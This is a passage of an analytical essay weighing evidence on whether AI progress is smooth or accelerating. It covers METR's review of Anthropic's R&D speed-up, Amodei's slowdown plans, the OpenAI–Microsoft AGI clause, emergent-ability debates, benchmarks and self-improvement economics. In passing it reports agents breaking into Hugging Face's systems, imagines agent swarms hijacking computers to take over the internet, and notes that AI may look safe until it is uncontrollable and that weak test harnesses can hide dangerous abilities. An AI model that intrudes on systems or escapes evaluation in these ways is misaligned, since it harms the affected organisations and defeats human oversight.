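Six weeks later METR, an outside nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a higher figure after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its main result, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain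 this. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the effects of the different causes add together, AI alone would have raised the rate by a factor of about 1.7, so the finding does not clearly contradict what Anthropic had said in September.

The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the tests, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica reports that it falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. As thezvi points out, the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Only the unreleased models make the curve look persistently steeper. The evidence for acceleration rather than a single jump therefore depends partly on systems that outsiders cannot examine. Even if progress has accelerated, one year of data can't show whether the pace will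 keep increasing or has settled at a higher level.

Employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may have exaggerated, but their estimates could differ greatly from METR's even if they didn't. If AI made half the work behind progress 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, overall progress would be only about 1.8 times as fast. Google DeepMind's argument about bottlenecks implies a similar effect. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

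Readers can't fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

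His reason is plausible, but it means Anthropic decides what the public may know about its most important threshold. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" line in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood.

### Slowing down without stopping

By then Amodei had called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

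Anthropic had already predicted in 2023 that progress could accelerate, but he explained why he had not wanted a slowdown then. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, he said, so studying them for signs of misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models were informative enough for researchers to use an extra year or two well. His reasoning resembles the case for saving a lead until late, which Scott Alexander had guessed at, and doubted, in 2023.

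Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access, and Altman agreed to match the commitment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that two researchers had recently left Anthropic and given warnings harsher than his. One of them, Jacob Coxon, said that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

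On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. A company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted one of 14 days. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

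Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer inadequate. After the September essay, he had compared Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. He now thought 85 was more accurate than 50. Häggström supposed, for the sake of argument, that self-improvement ran through six generations of Claude. Anthropic's 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. By Amodei's own estimate, then, Anthropic's wait is much too short, although Amodei called it a first small step and said that it might grow.

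Amodei still rejects a full pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because its benefits are so great. He believes people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise is hard to rely on, because in the worst of the company's 2023 scenarios, AI systems look safe until they are too powerful to control.

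## The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract and the commercial explanation

For most of the time that OpenAI described AGI as a point on a continuum, its contract with Microsoft depended on AGI being a definite event. Microsoft had paid for rights that would change when AGI arrived, so someone had to be able to decide that it had arrived. The companies published some of the terms. Others became public through leaks to reporters and through *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accuses the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

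### The terms from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of money for computing power, but building a product to earn it "would mean changing our focus". OpenAI planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal did not cover AGI itself. Brockman, who wrote the announcement, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

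A deal like this works best if AGI is easy to tell apart from earlier systems, and Brockman described it that way. He wrote that there had been a "step function advance" every year since 2012, each in a different field, but that AI systems still took a lot of manual engineering for each task. An AGI, by contrast, would be a single system that could master more fields than any one person, like a tool combining the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. Brockman was describing AGI as a distinct kind of thing, which OpenAI's posts about GPT-2 don't do. But he did not write that it would come suddenly, and he expected the computing platform OpenAI was developing with Microsoft to "scale to AGI".

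The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's case. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This is the Charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system". Read literally, the contract requires a single system to outperform humans at most work, whereas a hundred specialised programs that did so together might count as AGI under the Charter.

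Either version is hard to apply, partly because, as Morris and colleagues pointed out, people may not yet have put a capable system to work. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) points out that companies signing an agreement that depends on AGI need a more concrete definition.

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI in terms of profit. Maxwell (2024) reported in *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’*, based on documents leaked to The Information, that AGI would be achieved once OpenAI had a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. According to The Information's more precise wording, which Willison quotes, the systems needed only "the ability to generate" the maximum total profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which was roughly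 $100 billion.

This definition is odd as a description of intelligence, because an adequate assistant with two billion paying users might meet it. It makes more sense as a contract term, since Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI was able to pay its early investors everything it owed them. OpenAI had capped investors' returns since 2019, but the cap was high. In an email from that year, which GeekWire found among the court filings, Microsoft's finance chief Amy Hood called the cap "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was very constraining. The word "ability" could still have led to a dispute, because OpenAI could have claimed that a new model was capable of earning $100 billion long before it had earned anything.

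Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare this too early. It is unclear how this power was compatible with a profit test.

In October 2025, OpenAI gave up the power to declare AGI on its own. It needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a for-profit company, and according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, it stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not finish restructuring by the end of the year. Under the new agreement, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (public summary in OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners.

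On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their relationship was unchanged, as were the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. They did not say what the definition was. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* had already complained that the two companies had not named the panel's members or its criteria.

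Two months later they amended the agreement again. The table compares the terms the companies published in October and April.

| What Microsoft received | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| A licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended |
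| Exclusive hosting, on its Azure cloud service, of developers' access to OpenAI's models | Until AGI | Ended |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |

OpenAI (2026) described the remaining payments as "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The April announcement does not use the term AGI, but Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, and Willison both took "technology progress" to include it. The companies had replaced the achievement of AGI, which they could not define, with a date.

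### What a verified AGI was worth

A source told CNBC that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Quartz (2026). On annual revenue of $20 billion, that is $4 billion a year. Under the October 2025 terms, those payments would have ended once a panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would also have lost its exclusive rights. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would have recovered some of the lost payments as a shareholder. If every dollar OpenAI kept added a dollar to OpenAI's value, Microsoft's net loss on the payments would have been about $2.9 billion a year.

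OpenAI therefore had a reason to keep an AGI threshold in the contract and to want it low, while Microsoft had a reason to want it high or removed. It was a serious risk for Microsoft that OpenAI could end its rights by announcing a scientific breakthrough. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in Musk's case that the company had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" and wanted to be sure of its access to the technology, GeekWire reports.

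This counts against the simplest commercial explanation of OpenAI's language. If the company had chosen its words to suit the contract, it should have insisted that AGI was a clear threshold it would soon cross. Instead, in 2023, more than two years before the first of these amendments, it published the view that AGI would be one point on a continuum. Blurring the threshold at that time could only have made it harder to convince a court that OpenAI had crossed it. In August 2025, while the revenue share was still tied to AGI, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder notes.

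Some of his other statements fit the commercial explanation better. In December 2024 he predicted that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and matter much less, which lowers the bar for declaring it. A vague definition could also have been useful while OpenAI alone decided what counted as AGI, because it could threaten to declare AGI whenever a negotiation was going badly. Fortune reports that people saw this power as leverage. The threat was probably more useful than a declaration would have been, because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and, according to GeekWire, had an effective veto over major changes to OpenAI's structure.

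By April 2026 OpenAI may have had little to lose by giving up the threshold. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) attributes the figure to The Information, whose source was one person with knowledge of the deal. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* adds an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. Together, these figures imply that OpenAI would have paid Microsoft $135 billion without the cap. At a 20% revenue share, that means total revenue of about $675 billion, or more than $140 billion a year.

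At that rate OpenAI would pay Microsoft about $28 billion a year and reach the cap in roughly 16 months. The old clause would have saved it more only if the panel had verified AGI sooner than that. If revenue stayed at $20 billion a year, OpenAI would need nine and a half years to reach the cap, so the cap would save it nothing before 2030, while early verification of AGI under the old clause would have saved it billions. The exchange therefore suited a company that expected very fast growth and did not expect a panel of experts to agree on AGI soon. OpenAI also gained the freedom to sell through other clouds, which it might have considered reason enough to accept the exchange.

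Brockman said in September 2026 that the AGI era had begun, without saying which model began it. Because of the amendment five months earlier, no payment depended on the answer. That timing seems to fit a commercial explanation. But OpenAI had been calling AGI a point on a continuum all along, so the contract can explain at most why its leaders felt free to claim AGI so loosely.

### Releases, customers and regulators

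Critics allege other commercial motives unrelated to the clause. One is that the continuous view justifies frequent product releases. Court filings show that OpenAI was eager to sell. In February 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft that he hoped "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati, who then ran OpenAI's applied AI and partnerships, noted that the goal staff cited most often in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her the goal was important for keeping Microsoft's investment, whose next round could be as much as $10 billion.

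OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In January Nadella asked when it would start charging for subscriptions and said sooner was best. Subscriptions went on sale on 1 February 2023, and a little over three weeks later OpenAI published its argument for releasing systems step by step so that society could learn from them.

The filings also weaken the case that OpenAI planned the launch of ChatGPT as a way to learn. Toner and McCauley, board members who later voted to dismiss Altman, learned of the launch from social media, although the board's job was to protect OpenAI's mission. Altman called the launch a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

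GeekWire cautions that the documents are a partial record, chosen to support Musk's claims. Altman also gave Nadella a reason for hurrying to start charging that was less about profit. He said demand had exceeded OpenAI's computing capacity and users were having a bad experience. OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

The larger weakness in the allegation is that OpenAI did not need the continuous view to sell chatbots. A company that expected AGI to arrive suddenly could have argued that earlier models were not very dangerous, so it might as well sell them to pay for research. OpenAI said something close to this in 2019, when it proposed to fund its work on AGI by licensing technologies that fell short of it. Commercial pressure explains the releases well, but not why OpenAI used the continuous view to justify them, except that by 2023 the company had users to point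 to.

Another alleged motive is to reassure customers and investors. A bank that builds its customer service on OpenAI's models does not want to learn suddenly that they have become a different kind of thing, or that a panel's verdict has changed who may sell them. OpenAI promoted the April amendment as offering "greater predictability", and Reuters reported that the cap could help OpenAI's pitch to investors before a public offering of shares. Customers also had reasons to want flexibility. An analyst cited in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) describes a general shift towards buying models from several vendors to avoid depending on one.

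But investors may pay more for the prospect of a historic breakthrough than for steady improvement. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* describes AI development as needing vast amounts of cash, and a company that presented its next model as only somewhat better might struggle to raise tens of billions of dollars for it. If companies benefit commercially from describing AGI as gradual to customers and as a momentous event to investors, then neither description is good evidence of a commercial motive, since either could have one.

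The third allegation is that a company avoids regulation by never declaring AGI. Field observes that since the April amendment, OpenAI may never have to announce that it has reached AGI. Such an announcement would be a natural time for legislators to act, and OpenAI had already asked for minimal extra regulation of AI with roughly present capabilities.

There is little direct evidence for this motive. The analyst Wes Miller, quoted by Foley, said the amendment might "help distract regulators", but he was talking about Microsoft's hold over its customers, not the dangers of AI. OpenAI's leaders also later asked for thresholds that would bind them whether or not anyone had declared AGI, including Pachocki's proposal for mandatory safety standards. Avoiding the word "AGI" helps a company only if the law depends on that word, and laws based on a model's computing power or hacking ability would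 apply regardless.

### AGI as an argument that ends arguments

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, thinks the problem begins with promising AGI at all. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a milestone "so abstract and absolute" takes priority over every other goal. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate. He argued that people were not organised well enough to solve climate change, so the best hope was to build more data centres and let AI solve it. Under that argument, objecting to a particular data centre can look like objecting to solving all the problems AI is supposed to solve.

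AI Now says the promise of AGI also preserves the market by keeping money flowing into computing infrastructure that a few large companies control, and that it gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives. AI Now compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on that programme, hoping for broad advances in AI. The programme did not meet its own goals, and AI Now says it too relied on scaling up computing power and data.

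This seems right about how people use the promise of AGI, but that promise can help companies raise money whether or not AGI is near. On whether AGI is coming, AI Now relies partly on a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey dates from early 2025, before the gains in mathematics and software that the laboratories reported in 2026, so it's weaker evidence now.

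The continuous view may work better for the companies than the absolute milestone did, even though giving up the milestone might look like an answer to AI Now's criticism. Investors who were promised AGI by 2027 can complain in 2028 that it hasn't arrived, but they have no such deadline if the company promised only to move further along a curve. AI Now calls AGI an "ever-shifting goalpost". Altman and Pachocki came close to this when they set March 2028 as their target for a fully autonomous AI researcher. According to The Decoder, they said that they would "define what that means" at that point, which leaves them in control of the test.

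### Rejecting the threshold from outside

The AI Now Institute cites two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also deny that AGI is a milestone. They have no share in OpenAI's revenue and think its leaders' predictions are badly wrong, so their reasons help test whether someone could reject the idea of an AGI threshold without a commercial motive.

They contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project, which had a real milestone because nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for anything else, and because the bomb affected the war and world politics almost at once. They argue that no particular level of AI capability has special significance, so nobody could observe the moment AGI arrived. They also expect little to follow immediately, because businesses have to develop products, retrain workers and reorganise themselves before a new technology changes the economy. This took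 decades with electricity, computers and the internet. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and it was remarkable for how long it lasted.

They also explain why AGI has so many definitions. People care about AGI because of its expected effects on the world, but a definition has to describe the system itself. A system's properties only weakly predict its effects, which depend on where and how people use it. On this view, nobody can tell when a model is released whether it will transform anything, and historians might identify the first AGI only in retrospect. A company's declaration that it had built AGI would therefore give businesses, legislators and safety researchers nothing to act on. Such a declaration would have been worth billions to Microsoft and OpenAI only because of their contract.

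Narayanan and Kapoor thus agree with OpenAI that AGI has no sharp line, but they disagree on most other points. OpenAI's leaders describe a smooth path to superintelligence within years, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe an ordinary technology that spreads over decades. They also deny that capability will reach a critical point beyond which people can't stay in control. They distinguish what a system can do from the power it has, which depends on what people connect it to and allow it to decide.

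They probably underestimate how fast AI can spread in some places. The companies that build it are also its keenest users, and they don't have to wait for a customer to reorganise. Anthropic says Claude already writes most of its new code. If AI research is the first industry that AI transforms, slow adoption in hospitals and law firms won't slow the development of new models. AI can also affect organisations that haven't chosen to adopt it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without anyone there having decided to let them in.

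Still, they reached the claim that AGI has no sharp line by studying how technologies spread, and they had nothing to gain from Microsoft's payments. They also thought AI companies had the opposite commercial incentive from the one critics of the continuous view describe. In their account, the companies have enormous incentives to declare that some near-future system is AGI, because part of their value may rest on having promised it.

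## What measurements of AI progress show about smoothness

The companies could be right that AGI is a gradual process, whatever led them to describe it that way. Researchers have measured how AI improves over time and as developers spend more on it, and these measurements test whether progress is continuous in some senses of the word. OpenAI published the continuous view in February 2023 and said in March 2025 that it had given up the opposite view, so only results from before those dates could have changed its mind.

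### What researchers knew by 2023

The early results are now history, because they come from models far weaker than those of 2026. The most important are the scaling laws that several of Anthropic's founders helped to work out while they were at OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They recorded each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token and is the logarithm of the perplexity that Pachocki later proposed as a common scale. When neither the size of the model nor the supply of data held it back, they found that

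*L* = (*C*<sub>c</sub>/*C*)<sup>0.050</sup>

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power used in training and *C*<sub>c</sub> is a constant. Ten times as much computing power therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much lowers it by about 29%. The rule held over a hundred-million-fold range of computing power, and the shape of the network hardly affected it.

The curve had one visible irregularity, where networks went from one layer to two, and the researchers left single-layer networks out of the fit. They also calculated that their rules for computing power and for data would contradict each other at a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so the trend had to break by that size.

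This is strong evidence that something rises smoothly with inputs, but loss doesn't directly measure how useful a model is to customers. Kaplan and colleagues warned that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements". They compared loss with the size of the economy, whose steady growth doesn't show which inventions produced it.

OpenAI used such rules to predict GPT-4's performance. According to the technical report of March 2023, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on its own internal code from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. From runs that used at most one thousandth, it also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. On one reasoning task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022,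 so OpenAI had known for about six months that its predictions had worked when it published "Planning for AGI and Beyond". The technical report made the results public less than three weeks later.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Published evidence about what models could do, however, suggested that abilities could appear abruptly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

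| Ability | Model family | Parameters when it appeared | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Doing better at word problems by reasoning step by step | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Beating guesswork on an exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
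| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last ability shows how badly extrapolation could fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance at it, even at its largest size, and its developers suspected its basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded mainly because it was bigger.

The first two rows show that the threshold also depends on the method. A model trained to write out the steps could add much longer numbers using about 250 times less computation. Better training data could lower a threshold too, so Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability needs any particular scale.

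In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" They argued that many of the jumps came from scoring. As in the job with ten steps, a rule that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer makes steady improvement look sudden. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules of this kind. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came, its scores rose smoothly with model size. They also made image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

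Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they found the loss was already improving in small models whose answers were still no better than guesses. But they couldn't tell from the loss at what size the answers would become good. They also thought harsh scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on tasks where a model only has to choose a category.

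The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Schaeffer's team showed that when a measure of ability jumps, researchers can often find an underlying quantity that changes smoothly. But Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind later noted that researchers may think of that quantity only after the jump.

### Jumps in other technologies

OpenAI could also have consulted the search for technological leaps that Google DeepMind later cited. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported that the search covered 37 trends and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century's progress on the earlier trend, and five more that each added between ten and a hundred years' worth.

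The researchers had picked trends that they thought might contain large jumps, so AI Impacts (2015) describes the result, ten events in 37 trends, as only a loose upper bound on how often jumps happen in similar technologies. It concluded that even jumps of ten years seem to be rare, and it found the arguments that AGI would be an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress makes them much harder to find in a fast-moving field. If a quantity grows by 0.5% a year, a single improvement of 65% equals a century of progress. If it doubles every year, a jump of only ten years requires about a thousandfold improvement. AI could therefore change a great deal in one step without meeting the standard that Grace applied to older technologies.

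By February 2023, the published evidence was mixed. Loss fell smoothly, but many abilities seemed to jump, and large leaps in other technologies were uncommon. OpenAI's unpublished success with GPT-4 strengthened the case for smoothness. Schaeffer's reply also strengthened it, but came out after OpenAI's 2023 post, though well before its 2025 essay.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from dozens of standard tests (benchmarks) into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As Globaia explains, only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year.

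The line was less steep before that. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. Epoch linked the change to reasoning models, but OpenAI didn't release its first ones until that September. Either the estimated date is a few months too early or something else was already speeding up progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each of four capability measures, then checked how well each curve predicted the rest. On three measures, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside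 tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

So there was a jump. The best model's score from Epoch AI rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December. At the old trend of 8 points a year, that gain would have taken about 19 months instead of six, so AI was roughly 13 months ahead of that trend. Grace's study would not have counted this jump. But a legislature that had planned around the old trend would have found its timetable about a year out of date, and the gap would have kept growing because the new trend was steeper.

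Epoch's scores may not reveal smaller jumps, because the margin of error for the leading models of 2026 is about three points either way, which is 11 weeks of progress at the current rate.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. The table compares some of these estimates, called time horizons, with the same models' scores on Epoch's index.

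| Model | Released | Epoch's index | METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | About 12 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the source of the first four horizons, found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. In March METR corrected the recent figures, lowering them by up to 20%, which doesn't change the overall result much.

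METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The chart therefore can't show whether progress stayed on trend or sped up again in the summer of 2026, when Amodei believed AI had begun to advance drastically faster.

### How a smooth average can hide a jump

Epoch's index can rise steadily while models go from hopeless to competent at a particular task within months. The formula that Epoch AI used to combine mathematics tests helps to explain why. It gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

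*p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose *a* is 1 and ability rises by 14 points a year. A model's chance of answering goes from 10% to 90% while its ability rises by 4.4 points, which takes less than four months. If a test contains questions of every difficulty, the average rises steadily, as in the earlier example of the 100 tasks. If the questions are all about equally hard, scores stay near zero and then shoot up.

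ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, was much more like the second kind of test. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The best AI score under comparable conditions rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Epoch's index | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
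|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 155.0 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 166 | 62.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are only half a point apart on Epoch AI's index, well within the margin of error, but one scored almost four times as high as the other on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That was about 3.5 points higher than the best model's score in June, almost exactly what the trend predicts. Yet ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called the model "a noticeable step-function change". Both descriptions are accurate because the index averages Astra's gains in some fields with its weaker progress in others. Epoch AI found that Astra led in mathematics but not in software engineering.

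ARC Prize also suggests why scores rose suddenly. It had expected AI systems to need far more moves than people, even on games the systems could solve. The results were closer to all or nothing, because leading models played about as efficiently as people once they worked out a game's rules. A small improvement in working out rules could therefore turn a complete failure into a good score.

Some of an index's smoothness may also come from how tests are made. Test makers retire tests that models have solved and write new ones that are slightly too hard for the best models, while companies train their models to do well on what the tests measure. An index built this way will probably look smoother than progress on any list of tasks chosen in 2023 and never changed.

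### A jump from changing the software

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, without retraining. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model has to carry information forward in notes it writes for itself. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

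Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at the maximum setting. In the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at the "low" setting to 62.7% at the maximum. More reasoning didn't always help, since it scored 35.2% there with reasoning set to "none". Overall, the same model's scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on the harness and the reasoning setting.

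OpenAI had found a similar effect before Astra. In July 2026, it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9%, achieved with OpenAI's settings, with Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. TNW acknowledged making this mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the standard harness, the fair comparison is 7.8% for Sol and 62.7% for Astra. If OpenAI's settings would also have tripled Sol's score, it would have been about 23%, against Astra's 99.9%. Astra was far better than Sol either way, but the news reports credited the model with an improvement that came partly from the software.

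Shah and colleagues had warned that AI could improve suddenly without a new model, and a better harness is one way this can happen. A company that uses a poor harness to test a model for dangerous abilities could be misled, because the model may score safely below a threshold that a determined user could get it past.

### Whether AI research sustains itself

The fastest kind of takeoff needs AI to keep accelerating its own development. Several economists, most of them at universities or METR, worked out what would count as evidence of this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. In their simplest usable model, this happens when

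return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra AI capability from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the first term at about 1, because algorithms had roughly tripled in efficiency each year while research effort also tripled. They put the third at about 6.5, meaning that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score on Epoch's index by 6.5 points. The second term therefore has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

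The actual figure was probably lower. Between February 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's best public model gained 16 points, and the company's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If that gain came entirely from better models, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues thought the engineers had very likely overestimated the gain. Bottlenecks elsewhere in research would lower the figure further.

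That is reassuring, but 9% is an average over 16 points, and the authors think the return has been rising. If it rose steadily from zero, it would have reached about 17% by the end, slightly above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. In one estimate they list, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%. However, better algorithms have helped most when developers also used more computing power, so they might help much less if a company had only its existing chips. The calculation is useful for identifying what to measure, but the data are too poor to conclude much from the result.

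A feedback loop in AI progress could start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI can speed up. If both originally cost the same, making one free only doubles overall efficiency. By their figures, that is worth about 4.5 points on Epoch's index, or roughly four months of progress at the present rate. The burst of progress might look like the beginning of an intelligence explosion before it faded.

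In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd similarly concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before is stronger evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would sustain itself, because Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout.

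### Testing the four claims

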